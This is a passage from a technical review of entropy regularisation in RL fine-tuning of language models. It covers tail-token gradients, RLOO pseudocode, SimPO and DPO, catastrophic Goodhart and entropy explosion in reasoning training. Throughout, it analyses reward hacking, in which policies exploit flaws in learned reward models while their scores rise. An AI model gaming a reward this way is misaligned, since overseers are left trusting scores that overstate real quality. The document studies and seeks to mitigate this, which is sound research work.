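Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, argue that the tail makes entropy bonuses fragile. Their Proposition 1 starts from the gradient written in terms of probabilities:

∇H = −Σ ∇π(a) · (1 + log π(a))

They add up |1 + log π(a)| over all tokens with a probability below a threshold δ and call the total "total tail instability", or TTI. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, and for δ below 1/e each of the others contributes at least |1 + log δ|. With V the vocabulary size, this gives

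TTI ≥ (V − 1/δ) · |1 + log δ|

In the example, with δ = 0.0001, the bound is about 1.2 million and the actual TTI is about 3.1 million, but the total pull on the tail's logits is only 0.002. TTI is so much larger because it leaves out the factor ∇π(a), which is tiny for a token with almost no probability.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 1 that TTI is a diagnostic in probability space and that the actual update also depends on how the probabilities respond to the network's parameters. They add in the appendix that this response is generally small for tail tokens.

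Even as a diagnostic, TTI is hard to interpret. It is about 1.7 million for a uniform policy, although the entropy gradient there is zero. TTI also depends on an arbitrary constant. Changes in probability always sum to zero, so any number could replace the 1 in the formula without changing the gradient. Replacing the 1 with 21.14 would make the factor zero for every tail token in the example.

The bound is also vacuous when δ is small, because it requires V > 1/δ, which for this vocabulary means a δ above about 0.0000066. Hu and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with this vocabulary, fewer than five tokens on average have a probability above one in a million. This measurement shows how large the tail is, but its threshold is too low for the bound to apply.

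The misdirected pressure accumulates with response length, as Remark 2 claims, but so do the pull on plausible tokens and the gradient from the reward. Length alone therefore doesn't increase the tail's share, but it does increase the chance of sampling a bad token. Huang and colleagues put the probability of avoiding bad tokens at (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the probability of sampling one at each of T steps. With ε = 0.0001, a response of 8,192 tokens avoids the tail only 44% of the time.

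An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the tail matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with no entropy bonus, with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and with a bonus over only the more likely tokens. The scores on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, were 57.9%, 53.2% and 58.1%, respectively. The score didn't drop when the bonus excluded the tail, which fits their concern, although Proposition 1 doesn't establish the mechanism. But the drop with the full bonus was only about one and a half problems, and they didn't repeat the training runs to measure the variation between them.

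### Pseudocode and logging

Both versions below use RLOO on k responses to one prompt, with one update per batch of samples. Here logp[i,t] is the log-probability of token t in response i, and the sums exclude prompt and padding tokens.

The reward version with length normalisation:

```
for each response i:
    surprisal[i] = -stop_gradient(sum over t of logp[i,t])
    score[i] = r[i] + alpha * surprisal[i] / length[i]

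for each response i:
    A[i] = score[i] - mean of score[j] over j != i

loss = -mean over i of (A[i] * sum over t of logp[i,t])
```

The loss version:

```
for each response i:
    A[i] = r[i] - mean of r[j] over j != i
    for each step t:
        logq = log_softmax(logits[i,t])            # whole vocabulary
        H[i,t] = -sum over v of exp(logq[v]) * logq[v]

loss = -mean over i of (sum over t of (A[i] * logp[i,t] + alpha * H[i,t]))
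```

The stop-gradient belongs only in the reward version, because in the loss version the gradient has to flow through H. If the sampler masks some tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, the entropy sum must skip them, because zero times infinity is NaN.

The training run should log these quantities separately:

- **The task reward without the entropy term.** The combined score can rise just because the responses have become more random.
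- **Average entropy per token, summed entropy and response length.** *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the first two from the entropy of the final answers, and notes that none of the three shows whether the likely responses are correct.
- **The spread of the entropy term within each group, next to the spread of the task rewards.** This applies to the reward version and shows which of the two determines the advantages.
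- **The share of groups in which every response gets the same task reward.** The entropy term acts unopposed there.
- **Tail probability**, for example the total probability of tokens below one in a million. Average entropy can hide it. A step with 97.7% on one token and 2.3% spread over the tail has the same 0.39 nats as the worked example, but more than 200 times as much probability in the tail.

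## Over-optimisation when the reward is a learned model

A log of the task reward can't reveal over-optimisation, because the reward model's score keeps rising. A KL penalty offers some protection, so anyone who replaces it with an entropy term needs to know whether that term does the same. Çağatan and Akgün tested this in more than 40 training runs.

### Three model sizes and six coefficients

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise posts from TL;DR, a Reddit dataset, in at most 53 tokens. Each run used RLOO and made about one pass through the data. The reward models' scores were normalised with a running mean and standard deviation, so the scores of two summaries typically differed by about 1.

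The runs with a KL penalty used a default β of 0.05 and a learning rate of 10^−6 for every model. For the entropy term, Çağatan and Akgün tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, all length-normalised, at two learning rates per model. Each setting had one random seed. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which it chose the trained model's summary.

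| Model | Learning rates with the entropy term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10^−6 and 10^−7 | Over-optimised at the higher rate, stable at the lower |
| Pythia 2.8B | 10^−7 and 5 × 10^−8 | Over-optimised in every setting |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10^−6 and 10^−7 | Similar to the 1B model |

An earlier version of the paper reports that win rates for the stable 1B runs rose from 30–35% to about 50%, as did the win rate for a run with α = 0. Good runs with a KL penalty reached 50–55% at ten times the learning rate.

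A low learning rate kept the 1B model stable, but the 2.8B model over-optimised even at rates 10 to 20 times lower than the one used with the KL penalty. Size alone can't explain this, because the 6.9B model behaved like the 1B model. The cause could be something about the 2.8B model itself, its reward model or its random seed, but one run per setting is too few to tell which.

The win rates may also understate the damage from entropy. In evaluation, the models always chose the most likely next token, so a policy could have put much more probability on bad tokens without producing them. During training, the same policy sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so it sometimes chose less likely ones.

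### Total drift and the size of each update

Çağatan and Akgün tracked two KL divergences. The first, between the current policy and the reference model, measures total drift. The second, between successive policies, measures how much each update changes the output. According to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), limiting the first preserves what the model already knew and reduces exploitation of the reward model, while limiting the second keeps the optimisation stable. PPO's clipping rule serves the second purpose.

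Small updates can add up to a large drift if they all go in the same direction, and a flaw in the reward model can cause this. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. If each of 1,000 updates has a divergence of 0.00001 nats, the total is about 10 nats when they all go in the same direction, compared with about 0.01 nats when their directions are random.

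The divergence between successive policies stayed steady with the KL penalty, even in runs where a weaker penalty let the model over-optimise. It kept rising with the entropy term, including in runs that ended with good win rates. Rising divergence therefore distinguished the two objectives but didn't reliably identify the bad runs.

The rise is also surprising because the learning rate fell linearly during training, which should have made the updates smaller. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that maximising the reward without a KL penalty produces sharper gradients, which change the policy more aggressively. But their optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so larger gradients lengthen the steps only until the average catches up. Gradients that point in more consistent directions would have a more lasting effect.

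Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the idea of sharper gradients in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a larger language model as the judge. The gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge, and the true reward collapsed. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse. The experiment wasn't about entropy terms, but it links sharp gradients with a policy exploiting a flawed reward.

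Çağatan and Akgün also tested whether the failure came from limiting individual updates too loosely. They reduced PPO's clipping limit for the 2.8B model from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−8, but the model still over-optimised.

Clipping may be part of the reason. The first gradient step on each new batch starts from the policy that generated the responses, so no probability has passed the limit and the step is not clipped. AdamW's momentum then keeps moving the weights in the same direction, even where clipping has removed the new gradient. The limit is also relative to the latest sampling policy, so it moves as the policy moves. Tight clipping can slow the drift, but it doesn't bring the policy back towards the reference model.

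### Where the entropy term pulls the policy

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference between the objectives to how each one affects a policy that has already drifted. A KL penalty lowers the effective reward of responses far from the reference model. Entropy, they argue, provides "no analogous restoring force".

Taken literally, this is wrong. The entropy term does pull the policy back from any concentrated distribution, but towards uniform noise and not towards the reference model. Splitting the KL penalty into two parts shows what is missing:

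−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus, with coefficient β, and a term that lowers the objective when the policy generates text to which the reference model assigns low probability. A maximum-entropy objective keeps the entropy bonus but drops the reference-model term, which protects against strange text.

The next table gives an invented example with 50-token summaries. The reward model overrates one kind of summary (the "exploit"), and the policy has learned to write it. The last two columns show what each term adds to a summary's score, with β = 0.05 for the KL penalty and a length-normalised α = 0.05 for entropy.

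| Summary | log π_ref | log π | KL penalty | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −50 | −100 | +2.5 | +0.10 |
| Exploit | −150 | −30 | −6.0 | +0.03 |
| Gibberish | −500 | −500 | 0 | +0.50 |

Both terms favour the ordinary summary over the exploit, the KL penalty by 8.5 and the entropy term by 0.07, so the entropy term's restoring force is very weak here. The entropy term also favours the gibberish over both, although the policy would almost never sample this particular text.

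At the start of training, the entropy term favours the exploit. It adds 0.05 to the ordinary summary and 0.15 to the exploit, because the exploit is still rare. The KL penalty doesn't offset this, since the policy and the reference model are still identical and the penalty is zero for all three outputs. The entropy term starts to oppose the exploit only after the policy prefers it.

Much of the difference in strength arises because Çağatan and Akgün normalised the entropy term by length but not the KL penalty. For a 53-token summary, their largest α of 0.5 amounts to 0.0094 per nat of log-probability, about a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05. Their smallest α is more than 250 times weaker than the KL penalty. The entropy and KL runs therefore differ in the strength of the term as well as its direction.

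Raising α until the entropy term resists an exploit as firmly as the KL penalty does wouldn't make the comparison fair, because it would turn the ideal policy into noise. It would take a length-normalised α of 2.65. In the earlier example with five good tokens per step, good summaries would then have to outscore bad ones by about 27 points for the ideal optimum to favour them. No realistic reward model provides such a gap when scores are normalised to a standard deviation of about 1.

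At the strengths tested, the entropy term was often small compared with the reward. If two summaries differ in surprisal by 0.5 nats per token, the term changes their relative score by 0.025 at α = 0.05 and by 0.25 at α = 0.5. A small, consistent effect can add up over many updates, but training at the weaker settings was probably much like training on the reward alone. That would explain why α = 0 did about as well as the other settings in the stable 1B runs.

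### Training for low entropy instead

Çağatan and Akgün noticed that entropy was high in runs that over-optimised. To test the connection, they reversed the sign of the term so that it rewarded low entropy:

r(x, y) + (α/|y|) · log π(y|x)

| α | Pythia 1B, learning rate 10^−6 | Pythia 2.8B, learning rates 10^−7 and 5 × 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Too weak to control training | No gain over the starting model |
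| 0.05 | Stable, with win rates close to the KL runs | No stable gain |
| 0.1 | Stable | Eventually over-optimised |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Too restrictive, so improvement stalled | Eventually over-optimised |

The 1B result is striking because the model over-optimised at the same learning rate when the term rewarded high entropy. The outcomes also change in an orderly way as α increases, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for one good run.

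At 2.8B, the order was reversed, with stalled training at a small coefficient and over-optimisation at a large one. If low entropy reliably limited over-optimisation, a larger coefficient should have made it less likely at both sizes.

The mathematics suggests why the method could work early in training and fail later. At the start, log π equals log π_ref, so the reversed term has the same form as the protective part of the KL penalty and favours text that is likely under the reference model. As the policy changes, the term instead favours text that is likely under the current policy, including any exploit that has become likely.

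This objective also has no safe optimum. The optimal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, since this maximises the reward and brings entropy to zero. Training on the reward alone has the same optimum, so any protection against over-optimisation must come from the path that training takes. A model that drifts quickly could lose that protection early. The 2.8B model did change a lot between updates, which fits this explanation, but Çağatan and Akgün didn't test it.

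The size of the effect at 1B remains puzzling, because at α = 0.05 a difference of 1 nat per token changes the score by only 0.05. The paper concludes that minimising entropy can't simply replace a KL penalty, which adapts better as the policy drifts.

### What the experiments establish

The best-supported finding is that none of the entropy coefficients reliably replaced a KL penalty on this task, and that the stable 1B runs didn't need the entropy term. The latest version of the paper also makes the more limited claim that over-optimisation persists at conservative learning rates in some configurations.

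High entropy is correlated with over-optimisation but may not cause it. High entropy might lead the policy to sample more responses that the reward model overrates. Exploiting the reward model might instead move the policy into unfamiliar text, where its next-token predictions are less certain. Rapid drift could also cause both high entropy and over-optimisation. The reversed-sign runs at 1B are evidence that changing the entropy term can affect the outcome, but the 2.8B runs show that less entropy is not always safer.

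Zhang and colleagues' results on control tasks suggest that maximum-entropy objectives can cause problems even when the reward is correct. Çağatan and Akgün describe their finding as complementary, because in their setting the policy exploits errors in a learned reward.

A stronger test would repeat each setting with several seeds and compare runs at the same distance from the reference model. If runs with an entropy term then had lower real quality than runs with α = 0, the term would be a more likely cause. Comparing only final checkpoints mixes the entropy term's effect with the effect of moving further from the reference model.

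The experiments also cover a narrow range. The Pythia models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, and every run used one summarisation task with very short responses. GPT-4o-mini is only a stand-in for human judges. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication or direct reply. More recent work mostly focuses on the KL penalty or fixing the reward, and leaves open whether larger models would show the same pattern with an entropy term.

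### Limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty worked better in these runs, but Çağatan and Akgün's models still over-optimised when it was too weak. The right β depends on the spread of a reward model's scores and on how quickly its errors grow as the policy changes, so a value that works for one reward model may fail for another.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards a flaw in the reward model, but it leaves the flaw in place and also limits useful changes. Ackermann and colleagues say that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance. In their RLHF experiments, gradient regularisation achieved higher win rates than a KL penalty. However, their theory assumes continuous actions and doesn't rule out a policy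 settling in a region where the reward is smooth but wrong.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a more basic limit. It defines the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the response's real quality and X is the error. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed if it falls at least as fast as some exponential.

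Their first theorem says that if scores under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof moves a little probability to responses with enormous scores. Suppose a score above t has probability t^−3, and take t to be one million. Such scores then have a probability of 10^−18. A policy that raises this to 10^−5 increases the average score by at least 10, because it gives one response in 100,000 a score of at least a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats:

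10^−5 · log(10^−5 / 10^−18) − 10^−5 ≈ 0.0003

With β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.000014. If the enormous scores come from errors, real quality has hardly changed, since 99,999 in 100,000 responses are as good as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With a light tail, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of a score above t is e^−t, raising the average by 10 in this way takes nearly 10 nats when t is 1,000. A second theorem shows that for light tails, limiting the KL divergence also limits how much the average score can rise.

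The theorems carry over to language models because each token just extends the text, and the score depends only on the finished response. They show that bad policies with a high score and a low penalty exist, but training may not find them. A response with probability 10^−18 will almost never appear in a batch. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on the training dynamics, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. Clipping the scores would bound them, but it could also hide real differences between very good answers.

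The theory is more favourable when errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality. If quality also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, let quality and error have independent normal distributions with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The KL-penalised optimum then has an average quality of 1/β and an average error of 4/β. A fifth of the gain in score is therefore real, and weakening the penalty never lowers average quality.

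Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw real quality fall, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depended on quality. They also say it is possible that the reward models in those experiments had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models too.

Dependence between error and quality can do harm even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In a toy example by Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large positive errors on middling responses. As selection favours ever higher scores, average quality approaches 1, the top of the middling range, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising.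 Their paper gives the limit as 0, but the better middling responses need a smaller error to reach a high score, which pushes the limit up to 1.

To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 responses and scored them with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. Using the best one for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. This makes catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for Starling, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

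The first theorem holds for any reference distribution, so it also applies to an entropy term, with uniform noise as the reference. The outcome then depends on how the reward model scores random tokens. Kwa and colleagues also scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens. Scores from the Pythia-based model again looked normally distributed. Starling's were skewed towards high values, and the checks did not show whether their tail was light or heavy.

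## Why the same objective can work on a fixed preference dataset

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains a language model on a fixed set of compared responses, without a reference model or a reward model in the training loop. Its loss is closely related to the maximum-entropy objective. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that it outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on the same kind of data but uses a reference model, on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. A Mistral 7B model scored 21.5% after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 44.7% after SimPO and 40.3% after DPO.

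This success led Çağatan and Akgün to try the maximum-entropy objective online, where the policy keeps generating new responses during training.

### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the maximum-entropy optimum, π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both:

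P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(α log π*(y_w|x) − α log π*(y_l|x))

Replacing π* with the policy being trained and minimising the negative log of this probability gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the labelled pairs. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) linked reference-free preference training to maximum entropy in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, and Çağatan and Akgün extended the link to SimPO.

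SimPO's actual loss has two more ingredients:

loss = −log σ((α/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (α/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length and subtracts a target margin γ, the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Neither change follows from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün add both afterwards as practical modifications. (Meng and colleagues write β for α.)

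Length normalisation is easy to justify after the fact by starting from the length-normalised objective used in the online experiments. Its optimum rearranges to r = (α/|y|)(log π + 1) + c. The constant c cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards, leaving SimPO's two log-probability terms plus α(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). For responses of 100 and 200 tokens and α = 2, the extra term is only 0.01. Simply replacing α with α/|y| in the unnormalised reward formula would not give this result, because Z(x) would no longer cancel when the lengths differ.

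The margin has no such justification. With γ = 1 and two equally good responses, the formula gives each a 27% chance of being preferred to the other, but the two probabilities should add up to 100%. The margin is a training device, like the margins in ordinary classifiers, and the loss with it no longer describes how annotators choose.

### One pair through the loss

Meng and colleagues recommend an α of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. The table uses α = 2 and γ = 1 for an invented pair, before and after some training.

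| | Chosen (100 tokens) | Rejected (200 tokens) | Difference minus γ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π before | −80 | −140 | | |
| α · average before | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 | 1.46 |
| log π after | −85 | −320 | | |
| α · average after | −1.7 | −3.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The loss has fallen by two thirds, although the chosen response has become about 150 times less likely, because the rejected response's probability fell further. The probability removed from both must go to other responses, and this pair's loss doesn't depend on whether those are better answers or nonsense.

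Without length normalisation, the loss would compare total log-probabilities. If the annotator in the example had preferred the longer response, this loss would push hard to make long text more likely, because that response's total is 60 nats lower even though its average is already higher. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation, the Mistral model's score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero lowered the score less, to 16.8%.

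Liu and colleagues tested the reference-free loss without either addition, which is the version the derivation supports. It didn't outperform DPO with a well-chosen β. Much of SimPO's advantage therefore seems to come from length normalisation, and its benchmark scores are weak evidence for the maximum-entropy objective itself.

### Why training on fixed pairs is more forgiving

The most important difference from online training is that the policy never samples new responses, so it can't find and reinforce answers that a reward model overrates. Training also has no step that rewards a response for being rare, because α only scales the log-probabilities of responses already in the dataset.

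This is why SimPO can use an α that would ruin an online run. Its usual values are at least four times the largest coefficient in Çağatan and Akgün's online runs. Online, a larger α pulls the optimum towards noise, but Meng and colleagues found that in SimPO it kept the policy closer to the starting model, probably because a smaller change in log-probability then satisfies the loss.

The objective can work on a fixed preference dataset partly because real datasets contain almost no gibberish, so how the policy treats gibberish depends on what the pre-trained model already learned. If annotators had compared every possible pair of responses, including gibberish, minimizing the derived loss would lead to the full maximum-entropy optimum, with all its problems.

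Training on fixed data can still lead to over-optimisation. Çağatan and Akgün cite earlier work in which DPO and similar methods over-optimised before finishing one pass through the data. These methods treat a function of the policy's log-probabilities as the reward, and that function can become wrong for responses outside the dataset.

Çağatan and Akgün also suggest that the margin stands in for the reference model. The DPO loss is

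−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The second term has the same role as γ, except that it varies from pair to pair. During DPO training of Pythia 1B, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) stayed in what the paper calls a "relatively narrow range", so a constant would be a reasonable substitute.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the plots show batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs, and a constant can't reproduce that variation. In the worked pair, with the starting model as the reference and β = 0.05, DPO's second term is 3, or −3 if the labels are swapped. Most of the term's size comes from the difference in length between the two responses, so a fixed margin could replace the reference model only after length normalisation.

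The sign is also a problem. Çağatan and Akgün expect the reference term to be slightly negative on average, which makes DPO's target easier to reach, while a positive γ makes SimPO's harder. Since SimPO with γ = 0 still beat DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests, the margin can't explain SimPO's stability.

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's staying near its starting point to different causes: a small learning rate, preference data that covers many kinds of task, and the tendency of large language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They measured a fairly small KL divergence from the reference model, but they estimated it on the winning responses in a held-out set, so this is weak evidence about any strange text the policy might have started to produce on its own. They accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates, although they didn't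 see this with proper tuning.

A small learning rate can't be the full explanation either. Çağatan and Akgün point out that one of the SimPO configurations for Llama 3 used a higher rate than DPO did.

### SimPO on Pythia 1B

Çağatan and Akgün then trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on TL;DR, the summarisation data from their online experiments. They chose this setup as a harder test of stability, with a weaker model and an easier task than Meng and colleagues used.

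| Learning rate | Margins tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 | Over-optimised at every margin |
| 2 × 10^−7 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | Trained well |

At the higher learning rate, the log-probabilities of the responses in the dataset became extremely low, and larger margins made this worse. A larger margin keeps pushing the two responses apart after the policy has learned to prefer the right one. DPO is known to work at the same learning rate of 10^−6.

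These results complicate the claim that the objective succeeds offline and fails online. The same 1B model, trained online with an entropy term, also over-optimised at a learning rate of 10^−6 and was stable at 10^−7. Only the methods with a reference model tolerated the higher rate, so for this model the difference between methods with and without one is clearer than the difference between offline and online training.

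The case that offline and online training differ rests mainly on the 2.8B model, which over-optimised online even at 5 × 10^−8, and on SimPO's good results with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The larger models had different training data and were much stronger to begin with. Training the 2.8B model with SimPO on TL;DR would be a more direct comparison. If it failed there too, online sampling would be a less likely cause.

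### How much reference model is enough

The reference model matters, but Liu and colleagues found that a policy can be kept too close to it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on 64,000 preference pairs and varied β, which controls how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the better response a higher probability.

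| β | Mistral score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate output | 68.0% |

Both models did best with a β lower than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used, but quality fell quickly when β dropped below its best value. For Tulu 2, halving β from that value lowered the score below its level before training, and halving it again ruined the model.

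Anyone training on pairs can't detect this failure from accuracy on held-out comparisons, because the ranking columns keep improving while the text gets worse. Meng and colleagues saw the same thing with SimPO's margin, γ. Raising it kept improving ranking accuracy, but the win rate rose and then fell. Detecting the problem in either case requires sampling text from the policy and judging it.

Liu and colleagues also found that the damage is uneven across the vocabulary. With a small β, the probabilities of a few tokens end up far from those in the reference model, which probably makes the trained model unstable.

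Using more capable models as the reference improved the results, but only when the reference was similar enough to the model under training. A reference model, unlike a constant margin, can therefore supply useful information about which responses are good, as well as limiting how far the policy moves.

### An entropy term that keeps the reference model

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, report that an entropy term does help preference training in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A KL penalty reduced reward hacking in these models but didn't eliminate it. They attribute the remaining reward hacking to the low diversity of the pre-trained models' images. Adding an entropy term made the images more varied and reduced the distortions that appear after long training. It improved three existing versions of DPO for images.

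SEE-DPO keeps the reference model. Its objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β plus an entropy bonus with coefficient α, and the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(x, y)/(α+β))

The exponent on π_ref is less than 1, so the entropy term flattens the reference distribution without removing it. Suppose the reference model gives a sensible output a probability of 0.7 and a nonsensical one a probability of one in a million, making the sensible output 700,000 times as likely. With α = β, the exponent is ½ and the ratio drops to about 840 before accounting for rewards, so the nonsensical output is still heavily penalised.

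SEE-DPO's dataset also isn't really fixed. After each round of training, the updated model generates new images, a reward model ranks them, and the ranked images are added to the dataset. Its success suggests that an entropy term can be useful even with fresh samples and a learned reward, as long as there is still a reference model. It is an open question whether this holds for text, because image models, unlike language models, have no vocabulary full of wrong tokens that the entropy term could make more likely.

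### What to infer for an online run

SimPO's success shows that preference training can work without a reference model when the starting model is strong and the policy doesn't drift far. SimPO never rewards the policy for entropy on its own samples, so its success isn't evidence that an entropy bonus prevents drift.

The most useful lessons for an online run are to normalise by length and to start with a low learning rate. The coefficient doesn't transfer, and a good SimPO result doesn't make it safe to drop the KL penalty when the same model moves on to online training. The SimPO-trained model can serve as the reference model for that stage, which helps preserve what it learned from the fixed pairs.

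## Entropy explosion in long reasoning with checkable answers

When a program checks the answer, the policy can't gain by writing text that a reward model would overrate, because gibberish and fluent wrong answers both score zero. An entropy term can still overpower the reward and turn the output into noise. The task reward then falls along with response quality, so this failure is much easier to see than over-optimisation. The other common outcome is that the term has no noticeable effect.

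A weak entropy term has a lot to counteract, because training with a checker sharply lowers entropy. Huang and colleagues tracked the average probability of the policy's most likely token during PPO without an entropy term. It rose to about 0.99 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. With a learned reward model and general instructions, it reached only about 0.88. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to all-or-nothing rewards, although general instructions also allow more good wordings.

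### The coefficient at which entropy explodes

The threshold varies between set-ups, and sometimes between datasets for the same model. The clearest examples are in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models. The table compares them with Shen's constant-coefficient run.

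| Source | Model and training data | α | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 0.001 | Fell much as it did without the term |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 0.005 | Exploded by step 40 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 3B model, mathematics | Not given | Fell |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 3B model, mathematics and code | Same value | Exploded |
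| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.002 | Steady at first, then swung sharply after 175 to 200 steps |

Hu and colleagues found that at α = 0.05, entropy rose to its upper bound, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

Jiang and colleagues examined the output of an exploded model from a run planned for 714 steps, with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. They gave the step-40 checkpoint a problem from AIME24. In the original model, a small group of sensible opening tokens had nearly all the probability. In the exploded model, the distribution over the first token was almost flat, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. The rest of the response was nonsense, with high entropy at nearly every position. The original model had high entropy at only a few positions, often at words that set the direction of the argument.

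They suggest that the explosion may be a chain reaction, in which one uncertain token makes the following ones uncertain too. This probably happens, but it can't explain why, by step 40, the model was uncertain even about the first token, which comes straight after a clean prompt. That uncertainty came from the large changes training had made to the weights.

The "no effect" run, with α = 0.001, averaged 44.5% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, against 44.2% without the entropy term. The whole gain came from the 30 problems of AIME24, where accuracy rose from 21.5% to 28.0%. Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points on each of the other four benchmarks. In two weaker models, the plain entropy term lowered the average by 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

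Jiang and colleagues saw entropy explode at an α of 0.005, which seems to conflict with the sweep by Cui and colleagues, where entropy held steady at 0.005 and exploded only at 0.01. The difference in algorithms may explain this. Jiang and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so leaving out the division makes every advantage at most half as large. Relative to the reward, an α of 0.005 under Dr. GRPO is therefore at least as strong as 0.01 under the ordinary GRPO that Cui and colleagues used.

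This reconciliation assumes that both training programs average over tokens the same way. Jiang and colleagues' objective, as written, sums the reward part over a response's tokens but averages the entropy, which would make the entropy term far weaker than its coefficient of 0.005 suggests. Anyone reusing a published coefficient should check the code as well as the formula.

Rastogi and colleagues' result is harder to explain, since only the data changed, and they offer no explanation. Code may start with higher entropy because many details of a program, such as variable names, are arbitrary. Its reward signal may also be weaker, because their checker gives credit for correctness only if the program passes every test the checker runs. They abandoned the entropy bonus as unstable. They also noticed that inviting the model in the system prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want" raised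 its entropy, so a coefficient tuned with one prompt may be wrong for another.

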